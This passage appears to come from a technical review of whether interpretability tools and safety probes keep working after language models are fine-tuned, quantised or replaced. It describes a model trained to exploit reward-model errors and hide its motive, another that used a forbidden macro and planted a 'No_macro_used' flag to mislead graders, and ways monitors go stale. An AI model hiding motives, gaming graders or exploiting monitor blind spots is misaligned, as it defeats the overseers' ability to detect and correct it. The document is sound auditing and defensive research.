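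Karvonen and colleagues compared this method with their oracle on six models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous extreme sports advice. An automated auditor received either the lens's output or the oracle's description of d and had to work out what the fine-tuning had changed. Both methods averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the training data. Methods without access to activations did slightly worse.

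The oracle's only clear advantage was convenience. It needed one fixed question and no tuning, even though it was never trained on differences between activations. But the test could hardly have shown any other advantage, because a higher score required detecting that something was wrong with the model in general, and five of the six models behaved normally outside the subject of their fine-tuning.

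The length of d is even easier to obtain than a description, and Nghiem and colleagues used it to identify 76% of dangerous checkpoints. Its weakness is that harmless training also moves activations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with sensible ones. The sensible answers shifted activations 72% as far in the seven trait directions as the dangerous ones did, but less than 0.5% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned.

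### The hidden-objective game

A harder test is to find a motive that links many odd behaviours. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku such a motive. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed errors in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. One error was giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and hide its reason for doing so.

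Of the four teams that tried to find the motive, only the one without access to the training data failed. A researcher on the best-performing team used an SAE to find the key documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model prompts about AIs with worrying behaviours and read the labels of the active features.

That success depended less on interpretability than it first seemed to, because searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same prompt found the documents just as well. But the SAE did better when the researchers started from an odd behaviour, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data with that recipe finds more recipes, whereas the features active as the model wrote it included some for reward-model errors. Turning these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

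Anthropic's summary doesn't specify which version of Haiku supplied the activations for the SAE, so the game isn't clear evidence for reuse. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a later version of the game, in which AI agents did the auditing, gives a better indication. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the modified model, but failed with one whose training text lacked the invented documents. An SAE finished before the fine-tuning couldn't have been trained on those documents, so the agents would probably have failed with it too.

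### Natural language autoencoders in the same game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with their verbalizer and reconstructor, which they call a natural language autoencoder. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the modified Haiku and used the tools, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded its reports. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent, without access to the training data, found the motive in 12–15% of runs with the autoencoder and in under 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

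One of those other tools was an SAE trained on the same generic text at the same layer. It had features for individual behaviours, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that links them. The interpreter's descriptions did mention reward-model errors, and some named the invented study.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made both halves of the interpreter from the modified Haiku, which had already been trained on the invented documents, so the result doesn't show that an older tool still works. They trained the interpreter only on generic text, but its starting weights already contained the information needed to recognise the motive. The result supports rebuilding the interpreter from the model under audit, and suggests that an auditor can do so without the developer's fine-tuning data.

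If runs were independent, repeating the audit ten times would produce at least one success 72–80% of the time with the interpreter, compared with less than 26% without it. The auditor would still have to recognise the right report among the ten. The grading also somewhat favours tools that read internals. The researchers added a rule to credit evidence from these tools because the earlier rubric had undervalued it.

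The choice of layer could matter more than the age of the tool. Reward-model errors appeared in the outputs of interpreters trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, but interpreters trained on a layer two thirds of the way through described only the individual behaviours. The interpreter used for Opus 4.6 also reads a layer two thirds of the way through. Reusing one interpreter for several releases carries its blind spots into each audit.

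The financial case for reusing these interpreters is stronger than for reusing oracles. Training an interpreter for Gemma 3 27B took a round of supervised training, then a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 GPUs (576 GPU-hours). For its frontier models, Anthropic typically starts from an early post-training snapshot and applies the resulting interpreter to other versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report "good transfer between target-model finetunes", but say they didn't study it carefully.

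### Planted faults and natural ones

Most of these experiments may make old tools look better than they are, because a planted fault is often the main thing that fine-tuning changed. Wang and colleagues concede that misaligned representations are likely to stand out after such narrow training. A full post-training run also changes formatting, tone, refusals and much else, so a dangerous feature could easily rank below mundane ones like those in Anthropic's snapshot comparisons.

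Karvonen and colleagues tried to make the faults less obvious by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data. These conversations made up half of the data for the models that gave harmful advice, and 90% for the Taboo models. The oracle still found some of the secrets, so the results don't depend entirely on extreme specialisation. But they acknowledge that realistic post-training changes a model in more ways than the fine-tuning in their tests does.

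Planted faults can also be harder to find, since researchers often train the model to hide them. The Taboo models never reveal their secret word, and the modified Haiku conceals its motive. By contrast, anyone reading the Russian answers from early snapshots of Opus 4.6 could see the fault, and only its cause was hidden.

Wang and colleagues also studied a fault closer to a natural one, in a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks rather than from invented bad advice. The model scored 0% on their main test for misalignment, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests. The toxic persona feature, which they had selected using other models, was also more active in it. This suggests that a feature found with planted faults can help detect a different fault.

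During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task with an instruction not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the interpreter described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model had written nothing of the kind. This unplanned case shows that these tools can be useful outside constructed tests, but it can't be used to estimate a success rate because nobody knows how many similar cases the interpreter missed.

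## Safety probes left unchanged after an update

Developers use probes to monitor deployed models as well as to audit new ones. A deployed probe scores requests automatically, so if an update makes it stale, it can keep running for a long time before anyone notices. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often common updates make probes stale.

### Two models, four monitors and twelve updates

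Duan trained linear probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each probe detects one of four things: whether a prompt is harmful, whether it contains personal information, whether it describes a high-stakes situation, or whether it is really unsafe or only resembles an unsafe request. Duan calls the last the refusal-compliance monitor. Each probe reads the activation at the prompt's final token, at one of six layers. For every combination of model, monitor and layer, Duan trained five probes on different subsets of the training examples, then applied them unchanged after twelve updates.

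Five of the updates were quantisation methods, and the other seven were fine-tunings with small adapters. One adapter was trained for general instruction-following, one for safety and refusals, and one for removing personal information from text. Duan tested each of these three both as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights. The seventh fine-tuning used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a copy of the model already reduced to 4 bits. Three of the quantisation methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 test cells, each a test of one probe after one update.

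A probe had a large drop if its AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, and was unusable if its AUROC ended below 0.70. All the probes started at 0.75 or above, so every unusable probe also had a large drop.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
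| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Adapter on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantisation caused large drops in 16 of the 840 cells, or 1.9%. Dictionary features degraded far more in Duan's earlier experiment with 4-bit rounding, but that experiment used a simpler rounding method and a stricter test.

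The fine-tuning results are less certain than they might seem from the 1,680 cells. Merging an adapter hardly changes what the model computes, and almost exactly the same probes failed on the separate and merged versions. The five probes in each group also share most of their training data. In effect, the results come from four adapters on each of two small models, and none of the updates was a full post-training run. The QLoRA row isn't directly comparable with the other two because it covers only a safety adapter, while the others average over three kinds of adapter.

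### Differences between monitors

Across all updates, the share of cells with large drops ranged from 7.9% for refusal-compliance to 57.1% for personal information. These averages understate the risk after fine-tuning because they include quantisation, which accounted for a third of the cells but almost none of the large drops. Duan's counts are detailed enough to estimate the rates for fine-tuning alone.

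| Monitor | Median AUROC before updates | Large drops, all updates | Large drops, fine-tuning only | Unusable, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57.1% | 82–86% | 43% |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | 35.9% | 50–54% | 6% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | 21.0% | 28–31% | 6% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.99 | 7.9% | 8–12% | 0% |

The personal-information probes became unusable most often partly because they started closest to the 0.70 limit. They also had larger drops, for which Duan suggests two reasons. First, fine details such as a phone number may occupy directions that account for little of the variation in activations, and fine-tuning can easily displace such directions. Second, two of the seven fine-tunings directly retrained how the model handles personal information. The second reason can't fully explain the drops, because in a later test these probes lost 0.13 to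 0.15 under each of three updates, including ones aimed at other behaviour.

Suppose an auditor has 24 probes, one for each of the four monitors at each of the six layers. On these figures, fine-tuning the model once with an ordinary adapter would degrade about ten probes, three of which would be unusable. About five of the ten would be for personal information, three for harmfulness and two for high stakes. Fine-tuning with QLoRA would degrade about 13. Quantising the model instead would degrade one probe about half the time.

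AUROC can also understate the damage an update would do in use. A monitor that scores millions of requests has to keep false alarms rare. For the high-stakes monitor, the median loss in AUROC over all updates was only 0.014, but the share of positives it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. That figure normally assumes that someone resets the threshold on the updated model. Keeping the old threshold could give worse results, as it did for Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor.

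### Evidence that the signal moved

A stale probe could mean that the model no longer represents the property, or that it now represents it along a different direction. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated models and computed how much of the loss they recovered:

recovery = (A_retrained − A_stale) / (A_before − A_stale)

where each A is an AUROC. Over 42 cells the median was 0.981. If an update had lowered a probe from 0.95 to 0.80, for example, a retrained one would typically reach 0.947. The information was therefore still there, and still readable by a linear probe.

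This is not very surprising, because all four monitors detect properties of the prompt, which a model that still understands the prompt is likely to represent somewhere. An intention to deceive, by contrast, is a property of the model, so an update could remove or create it. Probes that read the model's response may also be more fragile. In a check on 12 cells, they lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

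Retraining recovered less in a study of reinforcement learning. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested probes on public snapshots of Olmo 3 7B as it trained on a coding reward. The prompts paired several names with tasks, and a probe had to identify which task belonged to the name in the question. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe trained on the base model and left unchanged, and to 0.792 for probes retrained at each snapshot, so retraining recovered only about half of the loss.

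Ravulapalli and Chadha note that this comparison can't separate a change of direction from a loss of information. Some loss is plausible, because the model's own accuracy also fell, from 59% to 51%, on a version of the task with ten pairs. But they also report that retrained probes showed no detectable trend over the same training, so the size of the unrecovered part is uncertain.

Training a model directly against a fixed probe can also make that probe unreliable, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports.

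### Repair without labels

If the signal has only moved, an auditor can map the new activations back to the old ones and keep the probe. The auditor runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and looks for a matrix A that makes A·h_new as close as possible to h_old, for example by minimising the average of

‖A h_new − h_old‖²

The old probe then scores w·(A h_new) + b. In the earlier rotation example, A would be the quarter-turn that undoes the rotation. Because w·(Ah) equals (Aᵀw)·h, the auditor can multiply the probe's weights by Aᵀ once, and monitoring then takes no more computation than before. Probes at the same layer can share one map, so the suite of 24 probes would need six.

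Duan tested such maps on 216 cells covering three updates. In 105 cells the probe hadn't degraded enough to need repair, and the map repaired all of the other 111. AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 for personal information (0.855 before the update) and between 0.954 and 0.958 for harmfulness (0.951 before). Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations for the same text.

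Duan's standard for a repair was fairly low. A probe passed if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, so one that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 could pass at 0.71. Typical results were much better, but they are the best label-free results for each monitor, and picking the best by AUROC requires labels.

Confirming a repair also requires labels. Duan used labelled test prompts to show that the 111 probes had recovered. Without labels, an auditor could check only how closely the mapped activations resemble the old ones, and the average error could be small even when the error along the one direction the probe uses is large.

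For monitors like these four, however, labels are easy to get. A harmful prompt is still harmful when a different model reads it, so an auditor can run the old labelled prompts through the new model and retrain a linear probe with little effort. A label-free repair would save more work on a monitor for deceptive responses, because a new model writes new responses that someone has to label. Duan's repair results don't cover such a monitor.

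Such a monitor would also be riskier to repair this way, because the map makes the new model's activations resemble the old model's. If the update has made the model deceptive on some of the texts used to fit the map, the map could remove the difference the auditor wants to detect. A retrained probe doesn't have this problem if its labels describe the new model's behaviour.

The method also requires activations from the old model. An auditor who expects to lose access to it can save its activations on a fixed set of texts beforehand. (Maps between separately trained models are harder to justify, and the next section covers them.)

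### Probes that use angles to anchors

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, try to build probes that depend less on a model's coordinates in the first place. They choose a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and replace each activation with its angles to the anchors' activations:

r_i = arccos( h·a_i / (‖h‖ ‖a_i‖) )

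where a_i is the activation for anchor i. They then train a linear probe on the list of angles. If an update rotates h and all the anchors together, none of the angles change.

Bakker and Louizos at Qualcomm developed the method mainly to move probes between different models, but they also tested it on updates. They trained probes for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the dataset used for Duan's refusal-compliance monitor, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. One version of the anchor probe uses a single layer, and another joins the activations from six layers into one list before computing the angles. The table gives the range of average changes in AUROC over four fine-tunings.

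| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one layer | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.048 to −0.081 |
| Anchors, one layer | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.065 to −0.130 |
| Anchors, six layers | −0.033 to −0.042 | −0.001 to −0.012 |

With one layer, anchors helped on the smaller model but hurt on the larger one. With six layers, anchor probes lost less performance than standard probes on both models, but the extra layers could explain this instead of the anchors. Separating the two effects would require a standard probe on the same six layers, which the update experiment doesn't include.

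A shared rotation doesn't seem to explain the six-layer result, either. For the figures in the table, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchor activations from the original model, so rotating the new model's activations would have changed the angles. They also recomputed the anchors with the updated model, which should cancel a rotation. This roughly halved the single-layer probe's losses on the larger model. The six-layer probe did no better overall, and its loss on the smaller model reached 0.065.

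The six-layer probe is still attractive in practice because, with the original anchors, it needs no new labels, fitted map or access to the old model. However, an auditor would need labelled tests to know whether it works.

The results for the standard probes in this experiment also cast doubt on Duan's ranking of monitors. In Duan's repair test, the refusal-compliance probes had a median loss of at most 0.010. On the same dataset, Bakker and Louizos found average losses of 0.048 or more, even on Qwen2.5-7B, which both studies used. (Bakker and Louizos say Duan's other model was Qwen2.5-3B, but it was Gemma 2 2B.) The fine-tuning data differed, and an average is more sensitive than a median to a few bad layers. But a monitor that was stable under one set of fine-tunings may not be under the next, so auditors should still check it.

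### Choosing which probes to check first

Checking 24 probes on one model is quick if the labelled prompts already exist. It is harder for a company that hosts hundreds of customers' fine-tuned versions, or when each check requires new labels. Duan therefore trained predictors to rank probes by their expected loss before anyone tests them on the updated model. The predictors' inputs include the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original AUROC, and the distance between the average activations of its two classes.

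To test the predictors on unfamiliar cases, Duan left out one update, monitor, model or family of updates at a time. Duan compared the predictors with a lookup table of average losses in similar past cases. The scores are Spearman correlations between the predicted and actual losses, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
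|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

Duan set a gain of 0.05 as the standard for success, and the predictors missed it only when tested on an unfamiliar model. The benchmark has just two models, so the predictors in that test were trained on only one. But an auditor also faces an unfamiliar model whenever a developer changes to a new base model.

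Duan rechecked the 30% of cells with the highest predicted risk and found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than with the alternative rankings. In a suite of 24 probes, 30% is about seven, so if ten had degraded, even a perfect ranking would miss three. The predictor can help decide which probes to recheck first, but Duan warns against using it to replace the checks.

An auditor can get much of the benefit without a trained predictor by using lookup tables, which require only a record of which monitors failed at which layers after which updates. Knowing whether the update was fine-tuning or quantisation is enough to separate most of the risky cases from the safe ones.

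### Keeping probes working in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of probes in a commercial model. The Google DeepMind team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to develop probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The main text shows what makes a probe expensive to retrain and how one can fail even when the model hasn't changed, but it gives no procedure for carrying a probe from one Gemini version to the next.

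The main difficulty was long prompts. A linear probe that averages its score over every token missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of attacks in very long ones, where a few harmful tokens hardly affect the average. A more flexible probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. Training it on long prompts reduced this to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts, although they had trained it only on short ones. A team that retrains its probes for every release would incur the extra cost of training on long prompts each time, but it would need to find a good design only once.

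Kramár and colleagues also trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This mattered less than the probe's design. Choosing the best start instead of a typical one reduced the weighted test error by a median of 0.003, while switching from the averaging linear probe to the best design reduced it from 0.064 to 0.025. An auditor with little time could skip most of the repeats, though the researchers still recommend trying several because individual runs vary a lot.

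These results also mean that an auditor should test an old probe on fresh examples of current use as well as on the old labelled set. A new release may accept longer prompts or attract different uses, so a probe could pass on the old test prompts and still fail on the prompts that users send to the new model.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model that reads the text. When about 8% of cases were passed on, the cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error are wide. The language model doesn't use the monitored model's activations, so an update can't reduce its accuracy by changing them, as it can with the probe.

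But a cascade protects against a stale probe only if the probe's score falls in the uncertain range. If an update has rotated the activation space so that a harmful request gets a clearly harmless score, the language model never receives it. An operator could check for such errors by also sending the language model a random sample of the requests the probe confidently passed. If the probe and the language model disagreed more often after an update, that would be a reason to retest the probe. The sample would have to be large because real attacks are rare. People would also need to review the disagreements, since Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about 9% of short attacks.

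## Carrying tools to a newly trained model

A new pre-training run starts from random weights, so an auditor who wants to reuse an old probe or dictionary first has to fit a map between the old and new activation spaces.

Duan repaired probes with such a map after fine-tuning, when the map only had to undo a modest change. A map between separately trained models works only if both models represent the same things in a similar arrangement. That is plausible for models trained on similar text, but auditors have to test it for each pair.

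### Mapping one model onto another

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. If the smaller model plays the part of the old release, the two maps are

h_old ≈ D h_new + d

h_new ≈ U h_old + u

where D and U are matrices and d and u are constant lists of numbers. The researchers ran the same web text through both models and minimised the squared error of both maps. They added a penalty for round trips, so that mapping an activation across and back returns roughly the original. None of this requires labels.

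To apply an old SAE to the new model, the auditor maps the new activation back, encodes it with the old dictionary and maps the reconstruction forward:

z = ReLU(W_enc(D h_new + d − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ_new = U(W_dec z + b_pre) + u

The auditor can multiply the matrices together in advance to get an ordinary SAE for the new model, with encoder weights W_enc D and decoder weights U W_dec. This SAE runs as fast as any other of its size. Each feature keeps its number, so the auditor can look up its old label and test whether the label still applies.

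Without further training, the carried dictionaries were poor.

| Old model → new model | Variance unexplained, old → new | Rise in loss after splicing, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m → Pythia-160m | 17% → 52% | 0.36 → 2.16 |
| GPT-2 Small → GPT-2 Medium | 11% → 39% | 0.08 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B → Gemma 2 9B | 21% → 42% | 0.50 → 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues give a partial explanation. The smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions than the larger model's, so D has to discard some. Anything the new model represents only in the discarded dimensions has no effect on z.

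Some concepts also transfer much better than others. The researchers computed directions that make Gemma answer in a given language. The 9B model's own German direction produced German answers to 85% of prompts, and the direction carried over from the 2B model did so for 83%. For Greek, the figures were 87% and 4%. Languages that were more common in the web text used to fit the maps tended to transfer better. Descriptions of sabotage or hidden motives are presumably rare in web text too, so an auditor should include texts about the behaviours of interest when fitting a map.

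Chat formatting needs the same care. The researchers left special tokens out of the text used for fitting, and suspect this is why instruction-following directions transferred less well between the two Gemma chat models.

### The 50% saving

The carried dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training a dictionary on the new model. For Pythia-160m, Chen and colleagues found that starting from it took 30–50% less computation to reach about 90% of variance explained. Their abstract gives the top of that range, a reduction of up to 50%. They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 but didn't measure a saving on Gemma.

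The count includes fitting the map, which took about 1% as much computation as a full training run for the new dictionary. One of the two things it leaves out is collecting activations, which the researchers assume are already on disk. An auditor who feeds activations straight into training would also have fewer to collect, because the training run is shorter.

Training the old dictionary also takes computation. Chen and colleagues estimate that fully training a dictionary for Pythia-70m takes about two thirds as much computation as training one for Pythia-160m. Training the old dictionary just for this purpose would therefore cancel the saving. Auditors who already have a dictionary for the last release can skip this step.

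If labelling and validation costs fall as much as training costs, a 30–50% saving puts A, the cost of adapting in the multi-release formula, between 0.5B and 0.7B. No carried dictionary in the table was good enough to use unchanged, so the auditor could skip the check and always adapt. Five releases would then cost between 3B and 3.8B instead of 5B. Adaptation after post-training can cost far less. Kissane and colleagues needed less than 1% of the original training data for Mistral's chat model.

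The saving may also shrink for better dictionaries. On the curves Chen and colleagues fitted, extra computation reduces the error faster for dictionaries trained from scratch than for adapted ones, though the fits are too rough to predict where adapting would lose its advantage. For small dictionaries, fitting the map can take more computation than it saves. The adapted dictionaries also inherited features that never activate, and the researchers had left out the usual remedy to simplify their estimates of computation.

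Reusing the old feature labels might also save work. Features initialized from the carried dictionary ended training closer to their initial directions than randomly initialized features did. The old labels are therefore more likely to still fit, but an auditor would have to check them on the new model.

A dictionary can also start from one trained on a neighbouring layer. In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries for all 12 layers of Pythia-160M on a billion tokens each, then trained new ones starting from the dictionary of the layer before or after. The new dictionaries reached comparable or better reconstruction with as few as 100 million tokens. Total training steps fell by 42% when dictionaries started from the layer before and by 46% from the layer after. These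 savings are smaller than the tenfold reduction in tokens for each transferred dictionary because some layers still need a dictionary trained from scratch.

An auditor who wants to study several layers of a new model could carry over one old dictionary, adapt it and extend it to the neighbouring layers. Neither group tested this combination, and it wouldn't help in an audit that uses only one layer.

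### One adapter pair per model

A map between two models works only for that pair. Ten models make 45 pairs, so an auditor with tools spread across many models would have many maps to fit. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) instead connects every model to one shared space, the Universal Activation Bus. Each model gets an encoder that maps its activations into the shared space and a decoder that maps them back out. To move an activation from one model to another, an auditor uses the first model's encoder, then the second model's decoder.

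The researchers built the shared space from the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. These models split text into different tokens, so the researchers cut each text only where all four have a token boundary. Each cut gives a matched position, where every model has read the same text. They trained the system to rebuild each model's activations from its own and from the other models', and to place the models' activations for the same text close together in the shared space.

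They then froze everything and attached a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by fitting only its own adapter pair. This minimises

reconstruction error + ‖z_new − (z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4)/4‖²

where z_new is the newcomer's activation in the shared space and z_1 to z_4 are those of the four original models for the same text. Because nothing else changes, attaching a model can't break tools that already work on the others. An auditor could also save the four-model averages for a fixed set of texts, and then wouldn't need to run the original models again for each newcomer.

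Attaching a model takes little data. The researchers tested alignment by taking OLMo's activation for one text and looking for the same text among 3,600 activations from another model. With 3,000 matched positions, the nearest match was correct about 89% of the time. With 10,000 it was correct 99.6% of the time, and more data brought no material improvement. But the researchers tested the tools with the default of 100,000 positions, and they typically used about 200,000 activations to put each model's numbers on a common scale. Both amounts are far smaller than the billions of activations that a large dictionary needs.

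### Old tools on OLMo

Kim and colleagues used the four original models to train one probe for each of nine properties, then applied the probes unchanged to OLMo. The average AUROC was 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original models. Most of the probes transferred almost perfectly, but the bias probe scored 0.853 on OLMo, compared with at least 0.956 on every original model.

Several of these tests were easy. For toxicity, the probe had to separate toxic comments from news articles, which it could do by recognising the style of a news article. Its perfect score on OLMo therefore isn't strong evidence that it detects toxicity. The refusal test was fairer because its harmful and harmless prompts came from the same collection of jailbreaks. The old probe scored 0.970 on that test. The paper doesn't report results for probes trained on OLMo itself, so the loss from reuse is unknown.

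The shared space saves little work for probes of this kind, because an auditor can retrain them on the old labelled prompts. Dictionaries and interpreters take more work to rebuild, so the results for those tools matter more.

The researchers trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on the shared space, again without OLMo, with 32 features active for each activation. On the overlap measure that Galichin and colleagues used (features active in both models divided by those active in either), OLMo and the original models scored 0.60 to 0.61. If s features are shared, the two models have 64 − s different active features between them, so

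s / (64 − s) = 0.60, which gives s = 24.

For the same text, about 24 of the 32 active features agree and 8 differ. The original models agreed with one another no better, so the dictionary lost nothing further when it was moved to a model it hadn't been trained on. But an auditor who relies on one feature needs to know whether it is among the 24 or the 8. The researchers illustrate two features, one for cardinal numbers and one for nationalities, and chose both from a group with high agreement.

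The shared dictionary also reconstructs OLMo's activations less well than a dictionary of the same size trained on OLMo alone. Splicing in the shared dictionary raised OLMo's loss by 0.398, compared with 0.128 for the OLMo-only dictionary. The researchers describe this as retaining 93.8% of the utility, but that measure is as flattering as loss recovered because both use zeros as the baseline.

### An interpreter that lost one concept

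The interpreter test is closest to an auditor's situation because the tool already existed. Kim and colleagues took a published interpreter, a natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, attached Qwen to the shared space, and translated other models' activations into Qwen's. The interpreter then described the translated activations as if they were Qwen's own.

The researchers scored the descriptions by training a classifier to predict from each one which of the nine properties the original text came from. It was right 95.3% of the time for Qwen's own activations, 88.2–94.4% for the original four models and 84.9% for OLMo.

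Sentiment accounts for the entire gap between OLMo and Qwen. On texts about sentiment, the classifier was right for all of Qwen's descriptions but only 6% of OLMo's. Averaged over the other eight properties, both models score 94.75%. The sentiment probe had worked well on OLMo in the shared space (AUROC 0.968), so the information was lost later, either in the translation to Qwen or in the description. An auditor who saw only the average would conclude that the interpreter had become slightly worse at everything, when it had failed almost completely on one concept. Auditors testing a newly trained model therefore need to report results for each concept separately.

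Even 95% accuracy here wouldn't mean that the interpreter is good at audits. The classifier scored 79.6% from the original texts alone, which an auditor can read without any tool. Finding a hidden motive is much harder. Even interpreters built from the model under audit helped an agent find one in at most 15% of runs.

### Compatible and incompatible models

These results cover only models that passed a compatibility test. Before building the shared space, Kim and colleagues fitted a simple linear map between Llama-3.2-3B and each of nine other models, then tried to match 4,096 texts across each pair. Four models matched at least 98.6% of the texts. The other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B) matched at most 4.7%, and the researchers excluded them. The same models passed and failed when Qwen replaced Llama as the reference.

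No model fell between the two groups, so an auditor can't count on a new release being at least partly compatible. The researchers don't establish what causes the split. But the test needs only about 44,000 matched positions and no labels, so an auditor could run it as soon as a model arrives to find out whether tools can be carried over this way.

Ten more models joined the shared space, but all of them come from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families that supplied the original four. This is encouraging for an auditor who follows one developer's releases, but it is weaker evidence for releases that change the architecture or the training data.

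The largest of the ten models, Qwen3-14B, has 14.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. After being mapped into the shared space and back, its activations kept only 59% of their variance, compared with 73% for OLMo and 98% for Llama-3.2-1B. The shared space has 3,072 dimensions, and several of the models with longer activations lost more variance. A wider space might fix this, but the researchers would have to retrain it, and they could then no longer promise that existing tools never need to change.

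A model that fails the linear test may still be readable with a more flexible adapter. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) used one to read activations from the chat version of Gemma-3-4B. Its interpreter answers questions about an activation. It uses one small language model, the decoder, for all the target models, and a separate adapter for each model and layer to turn the activation into a sequence of artificial tokens that the decoder can read.

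For a new model, an auditor can freeze the decoder and train only the adapter. The researchers tried this with a Qwen3-4B decoder that had previously learned to read Qwen's own activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the reused decoder's answers scored 0.346 for similarity in meaning to the correct ones. It was slightly less accurate than a decoder retrained for Llama, which scored 0.369, and an activation oracle made from Llama itself, which scored 0.362.

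Reusing a trained decoder also saves less training than it might seem to, because the new adapter has 241 million parameters to train, while the reused part of the decoder's training covers only 132 million. On Gemma-3-12B, Zhao and colleagues report that one pass through the data for both training stages took 14.3 GPU-hours with the 4-billion-parameter decoder, compared with 33.6 when Gemma read its own activations. That saving comes from the smaller decoder and stored activations, which an auditor could also use when building a new interpreter.

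Auditors also need to check the decoder's answers. After fine-tuning, the decoder became much better at classification questions even when it received no activation, because it had learned what such answers usually look like. An auditor can detect this by asking the same question with an activation from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't come from the activation. The researchers limited their texts to 64 tokens, so the tool's value on long agent transcripts is unknown.

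### Close matches that the model can't use

A map can reproduce activations closely and still lose information the new model uses. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. With all activations scaled to the same length, the mapped ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the real ones. They then inserted the mapped activations into the larger model while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

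| Change to Pythia-410M | Answers containing the correct one |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Small amount of the mapped activation added | 9.3% |
| Activations replaced | 0.3% |
| Activations replaced, length corrected | 0.8% |
| Activations replaced with mapped ones from other questions | 0.6% |

Adding a small amount of the mapped activations produced a gain within the margin of error. Replacing the model's own activations with them almost eliminated correct answers, and mapped activations from the right question did no better than those from the wrong one. Part of the problem was that the mapped activations were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length barely helped.

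Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to one pair of models and one task, on which the larger model was already wrong more than 90% of the time. Other researchers had more success. When Chen and colleagues replaced Pythia-160m's activations with mapped ones from Pythia-70m, the loss rose from 3.14 to 3.99, a serious drop in quality but not a collapse. Kim and colleagues replaced only the activation at the last token, and the receiving model predicted the same next token as before in 72–88% of cases. That is an easier test, because the model keeps its own activations for all the earlier text.

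The failure matters most to auditors who steer a model with carried directions or splice in a carried dictionary. A probe only reads activations, so it can work even when the model couldn't continue from the mapped activation. But cosine similarity is a poor acceptance test for both probing and intervening on a model, so a carried tool should also pass a test on the task it will be used for.

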